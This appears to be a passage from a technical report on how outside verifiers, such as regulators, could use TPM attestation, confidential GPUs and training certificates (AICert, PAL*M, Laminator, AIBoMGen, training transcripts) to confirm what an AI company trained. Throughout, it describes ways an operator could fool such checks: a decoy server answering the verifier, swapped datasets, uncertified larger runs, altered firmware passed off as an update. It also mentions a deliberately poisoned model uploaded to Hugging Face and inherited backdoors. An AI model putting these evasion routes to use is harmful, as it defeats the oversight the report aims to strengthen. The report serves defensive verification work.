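AWS lets customers check software by its exact hash or by its signature. PCR 4 can hold a hash of a boot program that contains the hashes of everything it may load, so a single value identifies all the code. PCR 7 can identify the certificate the customer uses to sign approved images. A rule based on PCR 7 still works after an update, but an old image signed with the same certificate also passes, even if the customer replaced it because of a security flaw. To exclude it, the customer has to issue a new certificate and rebuild the current images.

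The exact hash is usually better than a signature for an outside verifier, because it identifies which version the server loaded. A signature proves only that the key's holder approved that version. If the AI company under inspection holds the key, it could sign a special version without telling anyone.

Servers' software also changes in use. AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, a guide to software images that customers can verify, warns that if any change survives a restart, the server will no longer match its reference values. AWS therefore recommends a read-only file system that discards changes at restart.

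### How Google and Microsoft check their own fleets

Both companies have published descriptions of how they attest their physical servers. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, describes servers with several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. When staff assemble or repair a server, Google's management software records which parts it should contain. The software uses this record and the programs due to be installed to produce a signed policy for that machine. The policy lists each component's serial number, firmware version and expected measurements. It also includes a revocation number, which prevents anyone from reusing a policy that Google has withdrawn.

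Before Google's scheduler assigns work to a server, it sends fresh random numbers to the server's roots of trust and compares their signed responses with the policy. If everything matches, the server receives short-lived credentials and can do little useful work without them. Otherwise, the server receives no customer jobs, and the repair system tries to reinstall its software. The scheduler keeps the keys and revocation lists it needs on its own machine, so it can check servers even when other services are unavailable.

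Microsoft has millions of servers in its Azure cloud, adds thousands more every day and services thousands of others. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, each group of servers has an attestation service, running in a locked-down environment, that checks the TPM's boot log before a server may handle customer data. Among other things, the service confirms that secure boot is on, that the signing keys are correct and that debugging tools, which could read a server's memory, are off. If the server passes, the service issues credentials that only that server can unlock. If it fails, Microsoft blocks all its communications, and staff investigate the cause before the server can return.

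In both systems a failed check has an immediate consequence. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes this as essential, because a verifier does not improve security if nobody looks at its results. A regulator would not be issuing credentials, so it would instead require the company to explain each failure, and would inspect or fine the company if the explanation was inadequate.

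The two accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes a failure rate or the number of attacks detected. They are still good evidence that an operator can run the whole procedure across a very large fleet. But in each case, a single company owns the servers, sets the reference values, runs the verifier and acts on the result.

### What outsiders lack

According to the Trusted Computing Group, a cloud verifier checks both hardware and software. For hardware, it checks whether an approved manufacturer made the device, whether the operator tracked it through the supply chain and whether it is in the right data centre. For software, it checks whether the code came from an approved source and is the exact version intended for that machine. Operators can make these checks because they control their suppliers and their software releases, but customers see little of either.

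The group suggests that operators show customers a small part of this information, including who made the device, its serial number and proof that it runs the intended software version. Customers can check the manufacturer's certificates themselves. If the manufacturer and the cloud operator are separate companies, both would have to take part to deceive the customer. That safeguard weakens as cloud providers design more of their own chips. The group also concedes that an unexplained hash is useless if a government has forced the provider to install compromised software, because the hash would match the compromised version.

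An independent verifier makes it harder for the operator to falsify a result, but if the operator still supplies the reference values, the verifier can confirm only that the server runs what the operator said it would run. Microsoft runs the verifier for its own confidential virtual machines. The verifier checks each machine at start-up and releases the key to its disk if it passes. This is convenient, and Microsoft knows the expected values, but the customer has to trust Microsoft as both host and verifier. Google Cloud lets customers who need the two roles to be separate use a verifier run by Intel. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes two options, AWS's built-in check and one that the customer builds.

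The outsider, or a reviewer whom they trust, has to read the source code and then confirm that the program on the server was built from it. They can do this if the developers have made the build reproducible, so that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. The reviewer builds a copy on their own computer, hashes it and compares the result with the server's measurement. Without a reproducible build, the reviewer has to trust the operator's build system. Google acknowledges that software attestation "is only as good as the infrastructure that builds that software".

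Nobody can review every program on a server, so the Trusted Computing Group proposes two ways to share the work. A supplier can undergo one thorough audit that all its customers rely on. Alternatively, operators can publish the programs they install and put the hashes in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly alter. The log prevents an operator from installing a malicious version and later hiding that it existed, but it does not guarantee that anyone has examined the software.

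Publication lets the most people look for problems, but an AI company may not want competitors to study its programs. Birkholz and colleagues add that attackers can use reference values and evidence to find machines running vulnerable versions. Private disclosure to an auditor avoids both problems, but everyone else must trust the auditor. A company could combine the two by publishing only the hashes and letting an auditor see the source code. Outsiders would then know that the server was running the version the auditor saw, without reading it themselves.

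Firmware is harder to check because neither the AI company nor the verifier wrote it. According to Unmitigated Risk, no public database of good TPM measurements has ever existed. Formats for publishing them exist, but IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed CoRIM, one of the main ones, as a draft in early 2026. Most manufacturers publish no measurements, so each organisation records values from machines it believes to be clean. Edgeless Systems, which builds confidential-computing software, had to do something similar on Azure, where users cannot reproduce some of the virtual TPM's measurements and can only compare them with earlier ones. Other measurements there change too often to be worth checking.

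Recording values from a clean machine works for an operator who controls that machine. A regulator who takes the first reading from a company's own server would be accepting whatever was on it that day as good. Unmitigated Risk argues that manufacturers could solve this problem by agreeing to publish signed values, and compares this to the public logs that exposed wrongly issued website certificates. Browser makers could enforce the use of those logs by rejecting certificates that were not in them. No one yet puts similar pressure on server manufacturers, though large customers or a regulator could.

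Comparing an AI model's hash with that of an approved version is easy, but Trzupek notes in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* that there is still no standard format for publishing reference values for a model's weights, as there is for firmware. In Trzupek's example, a hospital runs a diagnostic model on an MRI scanner. The regulator is the relying party and wants to know that the hospital uses the version it approved. DigiCert, the security company where Trzupek works, would act as verifier and compare the two hashes.

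### A routine update that looks like tampering

In the earlier example with a simplified hash function, a server with firmware 412, boot loader 87 and kernel 655 finishes its start-up with 484 in the register. The manufacturer then issues a security fix that changes the firmware's measurement to 413. After the operator installs the fix and restarts the server, the register holds 448. A verifier who still expects 484 rejects the server, even though nobody has tampered with it.

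Suppose instead that an intruder had installed malicious firmware with a measurement of 731. The register would hold 964, and the check would fail in the same way. In both cases the event log replays correctly and shows the verifier that only the firmware entry has changed. But with a real hash function, a small fix and a complete replacement both produce a hash unrelated to the old one, so the verifier can't tell from the hashes how much the firmware changed.

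The verifier needs a trustworthy statement that 413 is a genuine release. If the manufacturer has published a signed list that includes 413, the honest server passes and the one with 731 does not. Without such a list, the operator can check its own records of which update it ordered, but an outsider has to ask the operator, which is the party under inspection.

Operators can also use the pattern of failures to judge their cause. Google reports that bugs in software releases cause most of its attestation failures, and it automatically stops a release when failures rise. Many identical failures just after a scheduled update suggest a routine cause, while one unusual machine deserves a closer look. A regulator who suspects the operator cannot rely on this pattern, because the operator could install altered firmware on every server and describe the change as an update.

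A regulator could require the company to submit new hashes, with the manufacturer's signature where there is one, before installing the software. The company would have to explain any later mismatch. TPMs could enforce such a rule. Wisehart describes how an operator can seal a key to a policy, so that the TPM accepts new register values if a designated authority has signed them. That authority is normally the operator or the machine itself. If the regulator held the signing key instead, a server with unapproved software would lose access to its sealed data. But the company would have to wait for the regulator before it could use an urgent security fix, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Advance notice with a later review would catch cheating more slowly, but the company could fix its machines without waiting for approval.

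False alarms are expensive with AI hardware. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause equipment worth millions to be wrongly condemned, and that large AI supercomputers have almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures can leave the whole system idle. If an outside verifier is often late updating its list, the company will have a good argument for ignoring failures, and a real violation could be mistaken for another late update.

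### Whether the right machine answered

A quote can be genuine and fresh, and list only approved software, yet come from the wrong server. An AI company could keep one machine running approved software to answer the verifier while a different machine serves its customers. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a machine is genuine, but not who owns it or whether it is the one at the other end of the connection.

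Operators solve this inside their own networks by using their own certificates. Before Google's production servers exchange traffic with another machine, they check that Google's certificate authority has certified that machine's key. Across the internet, the usual tool is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) explains that TLS authenticates the other side's network name but gives no assurance about its hardware or software. Attestation gives assurance about the hardware and software but does not authenticate the name, so engineers have combined the two in designs known as attested TLS. These designs link the server's signed report to the connection through a field in the report that the server can fill with data of its choice.

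*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* argues that such designs define identity ambiguously. In July 2026, SC Media reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found weaknesses in attested TLS that could leave a client connected to a machine other than the one it had verified (*Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*).

The IETF already had a working group, called SEAT, developing a standard for these connections. Its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires the evidence to be fresh for each connection and tied to it. The charter also commits the group to work with researchers on formal analysis, meaning mathematical checks of the design, while it writes the standard. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. *Intra-handshake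 (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that one affected proposal was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. By late September, the IETF listed one adopted document for the group, on goals and use cases. The proposals for the protocol itself were still drafts by individual contributors.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a complementary safeguard, in which an organisation endorses its own machines so that clients can reject a genuine machine that belongs to someone else. This protects a customer who trusts the cloud provider, but a regulator may suspect that the provider is directing the check to a specially prepared server of its own. The regulator would need a separate list, compiled by inspectors who visit the data centre and record each machine's key. Inspectors would have to update the list whenever the provider replaced a server or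 a TPM. A key on the list would identify the machine that answered the verifier, but the regulator would still need evidence that the same machine was doing the work in question.

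## Tying a trained model to its code, data and compute

Once a verifier knows which server responded and which software it loaded, the next task is to show that this software turned a particular dataset into a particular model. Someone has to record the training run as it happens, because nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights what data produced them. Publishing the code and data would not remove the need for a record. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that two runs of the same code on the same data can produce different weights, so an outsider who repeats the training cannot expect an exact match.

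Such a record is often called an AI bill of materials, after manufacturers' parts lists. It lists a model's datasets, base model, training code and settings. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI models, though few developers use them. If a developer fills in the list by hand, outsiders have to trust that it is accurate, so several projects have tried to back the list with hardware or a neutral training platform.

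### AICert, from start-up to certificate

AICert makes the most direct use of TPMs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Mithril Security, a confidential-computing startup, announced it in July 2024. Millet recounts in *AICert v1.0* that a year earlier Mithril Security had altered an open model to spread false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

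AICert covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's other documentation describe these steps:

1. The developer writes a configuration file that names the base model, the dataset and the training settings, and pins the model and dataset to exact versions by their hashes.
2. AICert starts a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud from a fixed operating-system image, and measured boot records the firmware and the image in the TPM.
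3. The server hashes its own connection certificate into PCR 15, which ties the developer's connection to this machine.
4. The server downloads the inputs, hashes them and extends PCR 14 with the result.
5. Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, trains the model in a container with no outside connection.
6. The server hashes the finished weights and extends PCR 8.
7. The TPM signs a quote over all the registers, and AICert returns it to the developer as the certificate.

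The link between the hashes taken before the run and those taken after it depends entirely on the measured software, so AICert leaves the developer little room to interfere. According to the project's code page, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the operating-system image blocks almost all network traffic. The firewall rules are part of the image, so changing them would change PCR 4, and the developer's client would then not connect.

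The certificate's compute figure has weaker support. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says the training library reports this number. Mithril Security considers it more accurate than multiplying the chip's peak speed by the running time, which gives only an upper limit. That is reasonable for an honest run, but the figure comes from software, not a meter on the GPU.

### One swapped data file

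The simplified hash rule from earlier shows what the certificate would reveal. Suppose, ignoring the settings, that the base model has a measurement of 305 and the data file has a measurement of 640. PCR 14 starts at 0, moves to 305 and ends at 125. The fine-tuned weights have a measurement of 266. The developer then swaps in a data file with a measurement of 207 and trains again, which produces weights with a measurement of 801.

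| Registers | What they cover | Original file | Swapped file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up registers | Firmware and operating-system image | 484 | 484 |
| PCR 14 | Base model and data file | 125 | 689 |
| PCR 8 | Finished weights | 266 | 801 |

The start-up value stays the same because both runs used the approved image. A verifier who has the original file can hash it, get 125 and see that the second certificate belongs to a different dataset. The developer cannot hide this by listing the original file's hash in the second certificate, because the list would then produce 125, but the TPM signed 689. Attaching the first certificate to the second model also fails, because that model's weights do not match PCR 8.

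However, the verifier cannot calculate in advance that the original file should produce weights with a measurement of 266, so they must rely on the approved software to link the two. A verifier who has neither the data file nor a trustworthy hash of it learns even less, because neither 125 nor 689 means anything to them. AICert's tool compares the start-up registers with known values, but users must check PCRs 8, 14 and 15 by hand.

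AICert's sample configuration also pins its inputs with SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have produced SHA-1 collisions, in which two different files have the same hash. An attacker has to prepare both files to exploit a collision. A developer who supplies the dataset could do that, so a verifier should insist on SHA-256.

### AICert's limits and what became of it

Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that their work was at an early stage. AICert could certify fine-tuning but not training from scratch. It required publicly available data and an Azure account, no third party had audited it, and nobody had tested its robustness. It also relies on a virtual TPM and on the cloud provider being honest, so it would be of little use for checking Microsoft or its business partners. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns against using it in production.

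The partners planned to add Azure's confidential GPUs, and Millet hoped to cover the full training process. There is little sign that either happened. A May 2025 copy of the code page shows the last change on 25 June 2024, a month before the announcement. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still listed AICert as under development in August 2025, and Vandendriessche and colleagues describe a tool that handles only fine-tuning in its fixed container.

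### Laminator and attested properties

An AICert certificate contains hashes, from which a reader can learn nothing about a dataset that the developer keeps secret. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by attesting to properties of the data and the model. A small program runs inside a TEE (in this case Intel's SGX) along with the data and measures a property such as the proportion of women in a medical dataset. The hardware then signs the result together with a hash of the dataset, so the verifier learns the proportion without seeing any records.

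Laminator can attest to four things: how an attribute is distributed in a dataset, which data and settings produced a model, how the model scored on a test, and which model gave a particular answer. A verifier can link these attestations using the hashes they contain. Suppose one attestation shows that 48% of the records in dataset A describe women, another that training on A produced model B, and a third that B scored 91% on test set C. The verifier can conclude that a model trained on data fairly balanced by gender scored 91% on C.

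No calculation can establish where the records in A came from or whether C is a good test. Laminator relies on outside certifiers, such as the organisation that publishes a benchmark, to sign statements about these matters. The verifier therefore has to trust the certifier as well as Intel.

In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan reports that attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of training can take about 15 minutes for a single step. When the model answered a single question, producing the hardware signature could take far longer than running the model, making the whole operation up to 40 times slower. Having the hardware attest once to an ordinary signing key, which then signed every answer, cut this overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%. The attestation tests all used small classifiers for tables,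 face photographs and film reviews, running on a processor without a GPU.

### PAL\*M and datasets too large for memory

In January 2026, much of the same group extended the approach to large language models in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). They used a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and included the GPU's attestation in the evidence.

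The main difficulty was the size of the data. The Pile, a public collection of text, is more than 800 GB, and training programs usually leave such datasets on disk and read records as they need them. The operator controls that disk and could supply the approved dataset while the program computes a hash, then a different one during training. To prevent this, the program has to hash each record when it uses that record. But training programs read records in random order, and a running hash like the one in a PCR gives a different result for every order.

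The solution was an incremental multiset hash, a type of hash that cryptographers had published in 2003. The program converts each record into a number, multiplies all the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime:

MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

The hashes can be multiplied in any order. With a prime of 101 and records that hash to 12, 45 and 7, the product is 3,780, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 101. If the operator replaces the record that hashes to 45 with one that hashes to 46, the remainder becomes 26. The real prime has 2,048 bits. The program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an operator who sends record 9 when the program asked for record 5 will be caught, even though record 9 is genuine.

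A verifier is more likely to have an ordinary hash of a public dataset than a multiset hash, so the program can compute both inside the protected area and attest that they are hashes of the same data. The multiset method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For work that uses only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets a program check any record against one value at the top.

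They report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but their percentages are the added time as a share of the total time, including the overhead. The table below divides the added time by the original time, which gives higher figures. All the rows with a dataset are for data kept on disk.

| Operation | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating word statistics for a book dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
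| Preprocessing 1% of that dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-question test | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat sessions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is a large addition to preprocessing, at about 4 milliseconds per record, but a small one to fine-tuning Llama, at about 311. In the single-question test, most of the extra time goes into hashing the model, and longer conversations spread that time over more exchanges. When the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once, which adds about 0.01% to GPT-2's training time. All these comparisons are with a machine already in protected mode,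 so they exclude the time that mode itself adds.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the design with the Tamarin Prover, a program for proving that an attacker who controls the network cannot break a security protocol. They confirmed that the secret keys stay secret, that a verifier accepts a quote only if the genuine signing component produced it on a machine running the measured image, and that the reported output came from the reported operation and inputs.

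The proof covers an idealised version of the protocol. It assumes that hashes and signatures never fail, that the processor and GPU form a single trusted unit, and that training is an abstract function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. The researchers proved one necessary property of the multiset hash by hand. They did not verify the Python code that takes the measurements, and they excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. A bug in the measuring code could therefore produce a false attestation even if the proof is correct.

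### AIBoMGen and the neutral training platform

Vandendriessche and colleagues, at Ghent University, did not use a TEE. They object that TEEs are expensive, tie developers to particular manufacturers and have a history of side-channel attacks. In their system, AIBoMGen, the verifier trusts the training platform instead. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface and cannot log in or run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.

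On a machine with one consumer GPU, producing the document took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to all the recorded files. An attacker who broke out of the container or stole the platform's signing key could still falsify the record.

The platform accepts only approved workflows, currently for classification and regression in TensorFlow, because a developer who could run arbitrary code might forge the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. That seems plausible for a bank's credit-scoring model, but a leading AI company would have to move its training into somebody else's data centre and get its code approved first. If the company ran the platform itself, the signature would add little to the company's own assurance.

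### Training transcripts and partial reruns

A verifier can rerun sampled segments of the training instead of relying on a certificate. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on each AI chip pause at random moments, hash the weights in the chip's memory and save the hash, which would tie those segments to the chips that did the work. The moments need to be random because an operator who could predict them could swap in decoy weights just beforehand. A large model is spread over many chips, so each hash covers only part of it.

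Meanwhile, the developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings, the random seed (the number that determines the program's "random" choices), the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. An inspector later takes a hash from a chip and asks for the transcript that explains it. On a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and sees whether the result is close enough to the next:

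‖W(recorded) − W(rerun)‖ < ε

Here W stands for the weights, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will tolerate.

The procedure comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. Someone who steals the final weights does not have the training history, which the method's inventors thought would be hard to fake. Other researchers then found ways to fake one. Shavit's problem is harder because a dishonest developer has the true history to work from and may be willing to spend more on disguising it than the training cost. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

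Some precautions would make forgery harder. A verifier could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short seed, so that it could not pass off the second half of a long run as a new one. The verifier could also require the developer to log a hash of the data and settings before the run, when nobody yet knows which weights the chips will record. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this second rule to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data is generated during the run. AI companies now rely heavily on this method.

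Reruns also diverge when everyone is honest, because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next or between types of GPU. These small differences grow over many training steps.

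The verifier therefore has to set ε high enough to accept honest developers but low enough to make forgery difficult. Shorter segments leave less time for the differences to grow, but they require more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences in a small test, reproducing training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters. Their program calculates at higher precision than it needs, rounds after intermediate steps and shares its rounding decisions with the auditor, whose machine can then round the same way.

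*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a check that doesn't require an exact match. A model fits a piece of data unusually well for a while after training on it. If the transcript lists certain records just before a checkpoint, the model saved there should therefore do noticeably better on them than on comparable records. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

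Partial reruns give evidence that the recorded training leads to the recorded weights. With AICert and PAL\*M, the verifier has to trust measured software for this. Partial reruns still require trustworthy hardware, because the snapshots come from firmware on the developer's own chips. Shavit expected that a well-resourced owner could defeat the chips' attestation, and so proposed physically inspecting a random sample of the chips.

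### From a certificate to a claim

An AICert certificate cannot show that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data or that it introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm both. Mithril Security says in its documentation that AICert does not inspect code or data for threats and that somebody else has to. A hash only identifies a file, so someone has to search the file to find out whether it contains a copyrighted novel. Whether the developer was allowed to use the novel depends on licences and the law.

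AICert's certificate also doesn't show how the base model was trained. The sample configuration starts from TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the certificate identifies only which version was used. If TinyLlama had a backdoor, the fine-tuned model could inherit it and still have a valid certificate. The verifier would need a separate certificate for TinyLlama's original training, which AICert cannot produce.

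Property attestation can help when a program can test for the property. A regulator could supply a program that searches a secret dataset for banned genetic sequences, and the TEE could attest to the result. The program will find only what it was written to detect. A dataset would probably pass if each record looked ordinary but training on all of them together gave a model a hidden behaviour. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform would also accept poisoned data in a valid format.

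A verifier can estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, which is better than relying on the training library's figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). If attested evidence shows that a model has 10^11 parameters and trained on 10^13 tokens, the run took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

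That estimate covers one run. Suppose the company had earlier trained a much larger model without a certificate and used that model's answers as the dataset for the certified run. Every hash in the certificate would be correct, but the total compute behind the finished model could be far above the threshold. A company could also train several versions and certify only the one that looks best. The other runs would not appear in the certificate, and finding them takes different methods.

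### The distance to a frontier run

The largest model that any of these projects trained from scratch with hardware attestation was GPT-2, which took about seven hours on one H100. At the chip's peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, that run would have used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, about 1/400,000 of the EU threshold. The fine-tuning tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, also on one GPU.

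A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once. Each server could attest to its own share of the data, and multiplying the servers' multiset hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset. But the servers also exchange weight updates throughout the run, and a server that sent false updates could change the model even if every data hash was correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Protected mode also adds overhead when many chips have to communicate.

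Long runs also stop and restart, often because a component has failed. A TPM's registers reset when the server reboots, so one quote cannot cover the whole run. The developer would have to certify each stretch separately and show that it started with the same weights the previous one ended with. With 1,000 servers and 100 restarts, that makes about 100,000 certificates. Software could check them quickly, but the verifier would have to decide how to treat any that were missing.

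Restarts also cause a problem for the multiset hash. After a crash, the training program returns to its last checkpoint and rereads some records, which breaks the rule that it must read each record once. The developer would need to keep a separate hash for each interval between checkpoints and discard the hash for the interrupted interval.

Engineers also fix bugs and adjust settings while a run is in progress. Aguirre and Millet expected that developers under competitive pressure would be tempted to under-report these unplanned changes. As with updates to a server, the verifier has to approve the new measurement that results from each change. If a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $2 per chip per hour, waiting a day for approval would cost $480,000. Reviewing the change afterwards would avoid that cost if the developer kept a transcript from which the verifier could rerun the affected part of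 the run.

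## Extending the check from the server to AI chips and clusters

GPUs or similar chips, known as accelerators, do almost all the arithmetic in a training run, but a server's TPM records little about them. Its registers cover the firmware, boot loader and kernel of the main processor. A GPU has its own control processor, firmware and memory and, in a large server, fast links to other GPUs that bypass the main processor. A server could therefore pass every TPM check described so far while its GPUs ran old firmware with a known flaw.

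The formal proof behind PAL\*M avoided this problem by assuming that the processor and the GPU form one trusted unit. Since 2023, NVIDIA has offered a way to build such a unit by extending a confidential virtual machine to cover the GPU.

### GPU attestation step by step

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the chips start up and connect to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how a verifier then checks them. Together they give this sequence:

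1. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. Software, firmware and the host machine cannot read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and refuses to run anything else. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.
3. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and assigns it to a confidential virtual machine.
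4. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees a secret key with the GPU's firmware. They use a method that keeps the key secret even from someone who sees every message.
5. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings. The main processor signs its own report on the virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.
6. A verifier compares both reports with reference values. Only if they match does the GPU accept programs, and only then does the model's owner release the key that decrypts the model.

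The verifier needs both the GPU's report and the processor's report. The GPU's report shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware in confidential mode, but it does not identify the training program. The virtual machine sends that program to the GPU, so the evidence for it is in the processor's report and whatever the virtual machine measured after launch. The processor's report does not cover the GPU's firmware.

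The verifier relies heavily on NVIDIA for the GPU's half of the evidence, because NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and runs a verification service. NVIDIA's release notes also list a verifier that customers can run themselves, but the root key is still NVIDIA's. Having reference values from the manufacturer is a practical advantage over server firmware, for which no public list of good measurements exists.

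After the check, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the processor encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Each message uses a new counter value, and the receiver keeps its own count. If an attacker resends an old message, the counts differ and decryption fails. The GPU also closes its debugging port and provides only basic health readings to the server's management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians can normally reach everything in the machine.

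Access controls protect the data in the GPU's own memory, which is not encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Confidential mode complicates compute accounting, the signed meter readings that O'Gara and colleagues proposed. The GPU's performance counters could reveal what a customer is computing, so NVIDIA turns them off in this mode. A developer mode keeps the encryption but makes the counters available again, with the same risk. To meter compute without exposing the customer's work, a regulator would need NVIDIA to add a signed total that revealed nothing else.

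### From one GPU to 72

NVIDIA has widened the protected area with each generation, but the dates of its announcements are a poor guide to what customers can use.

The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, came first. NVIDIA issued its documentation for early users in July 2023 and for general release in February 2024. In this mode, each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented such a machine from Google Cloud, so this mode is in commercial use.

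NVIDIA then released a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a Hopper server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's announcement of general availability, the evidence covers both the GPUs and the switches, and the company left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The design treats those links as private because no other customer shares them.

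NVIDIA added encryption to the links in its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Up to eight GPUs can share a virtual machine, or the operator can divide the eight into protected groups of one, two or four. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two separate two-GPU groups on one B300 server at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. A software fault on the host prevented them from testing all eight together. Two other teams ran eight Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode in 2026, so this is also a working product.

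The next step is a whole rack, such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, with encryption on every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA's product page describes the rack as one security domain that performs almost as well as it would without encryption, but gives no measurements. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that manufacturing was under way for release in autumn 2026. In July, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a rack running OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's own laboratory. This shows that the hardware worked, but not that anyone had used it in confidential mode for real training.

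Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 NVIDIA extended support for confidential computing to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin servers. NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI developer run its own software directly on a rented server, without a cloud provider's virtual machine. This protects the developer's model from the cloud provider, but a regulator checking the developer would gain nothing unless the developer passed on the evidence.

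| Hardware | Largest protected unit | Links between GPUs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first mode | 1 GPU | Not used | On sale, with outside tests |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | On sale, with outside tests |
| Blackwell server | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | On sale, with outside tests |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Announced, with racks in production; performance rests on NVIDIA's word |

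Confidential computing therefore works across several GPUs, although Ansari's April 2026 survey relied on a 2024 report that it did not. NVIDIA's white paper listed both eight-GPU modes by August 2025. Ansari's cautious rating may still be right for training runs that span many servers, but a lack of multi-GPU protection is no longer a reason for it.

### What protection costs on eight Blackwell GPUs

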